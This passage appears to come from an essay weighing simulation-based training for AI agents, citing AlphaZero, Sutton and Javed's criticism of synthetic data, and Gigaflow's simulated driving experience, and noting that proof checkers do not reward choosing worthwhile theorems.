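The argument for training in simulation is that it removes the delay between trials. A simulated agent can go through thousands of rounds in a day, and if its skills transfer, it may need only a little real experience afterwards. AlphaZero discovered excellent strategies this way, given only the rules.

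The main difficulty is that an agent can learn from a simulator only what follows from the simulator's rules. In a simulation of Newton's laws, an agent could invent new machines but couldn't discover quantum mechanics. A group of agents could invent a language, but it wouldn't be English. And an agent couldn't find an unknown cause of Alzheimer's disease by studying a simulated patient unless the people who wrote the simulator happened to include it.

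Sutton's own views count against relying on simulation. He and Javed say that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting what it has learned. They call synthetic data "a big mistake".

Learning without human data also takes a lot of experience. Gigaflow's policy took 9,500 simulated years to learn to drive, and driving is only one of the skills that a general agent would need. Mathematics may be the best place to try this, since its rules are exact and take little compute to apply. But an agent that had never seen human mathematics would also have to work out which theorems were worth proving, and a proof checker gives no reward for that.
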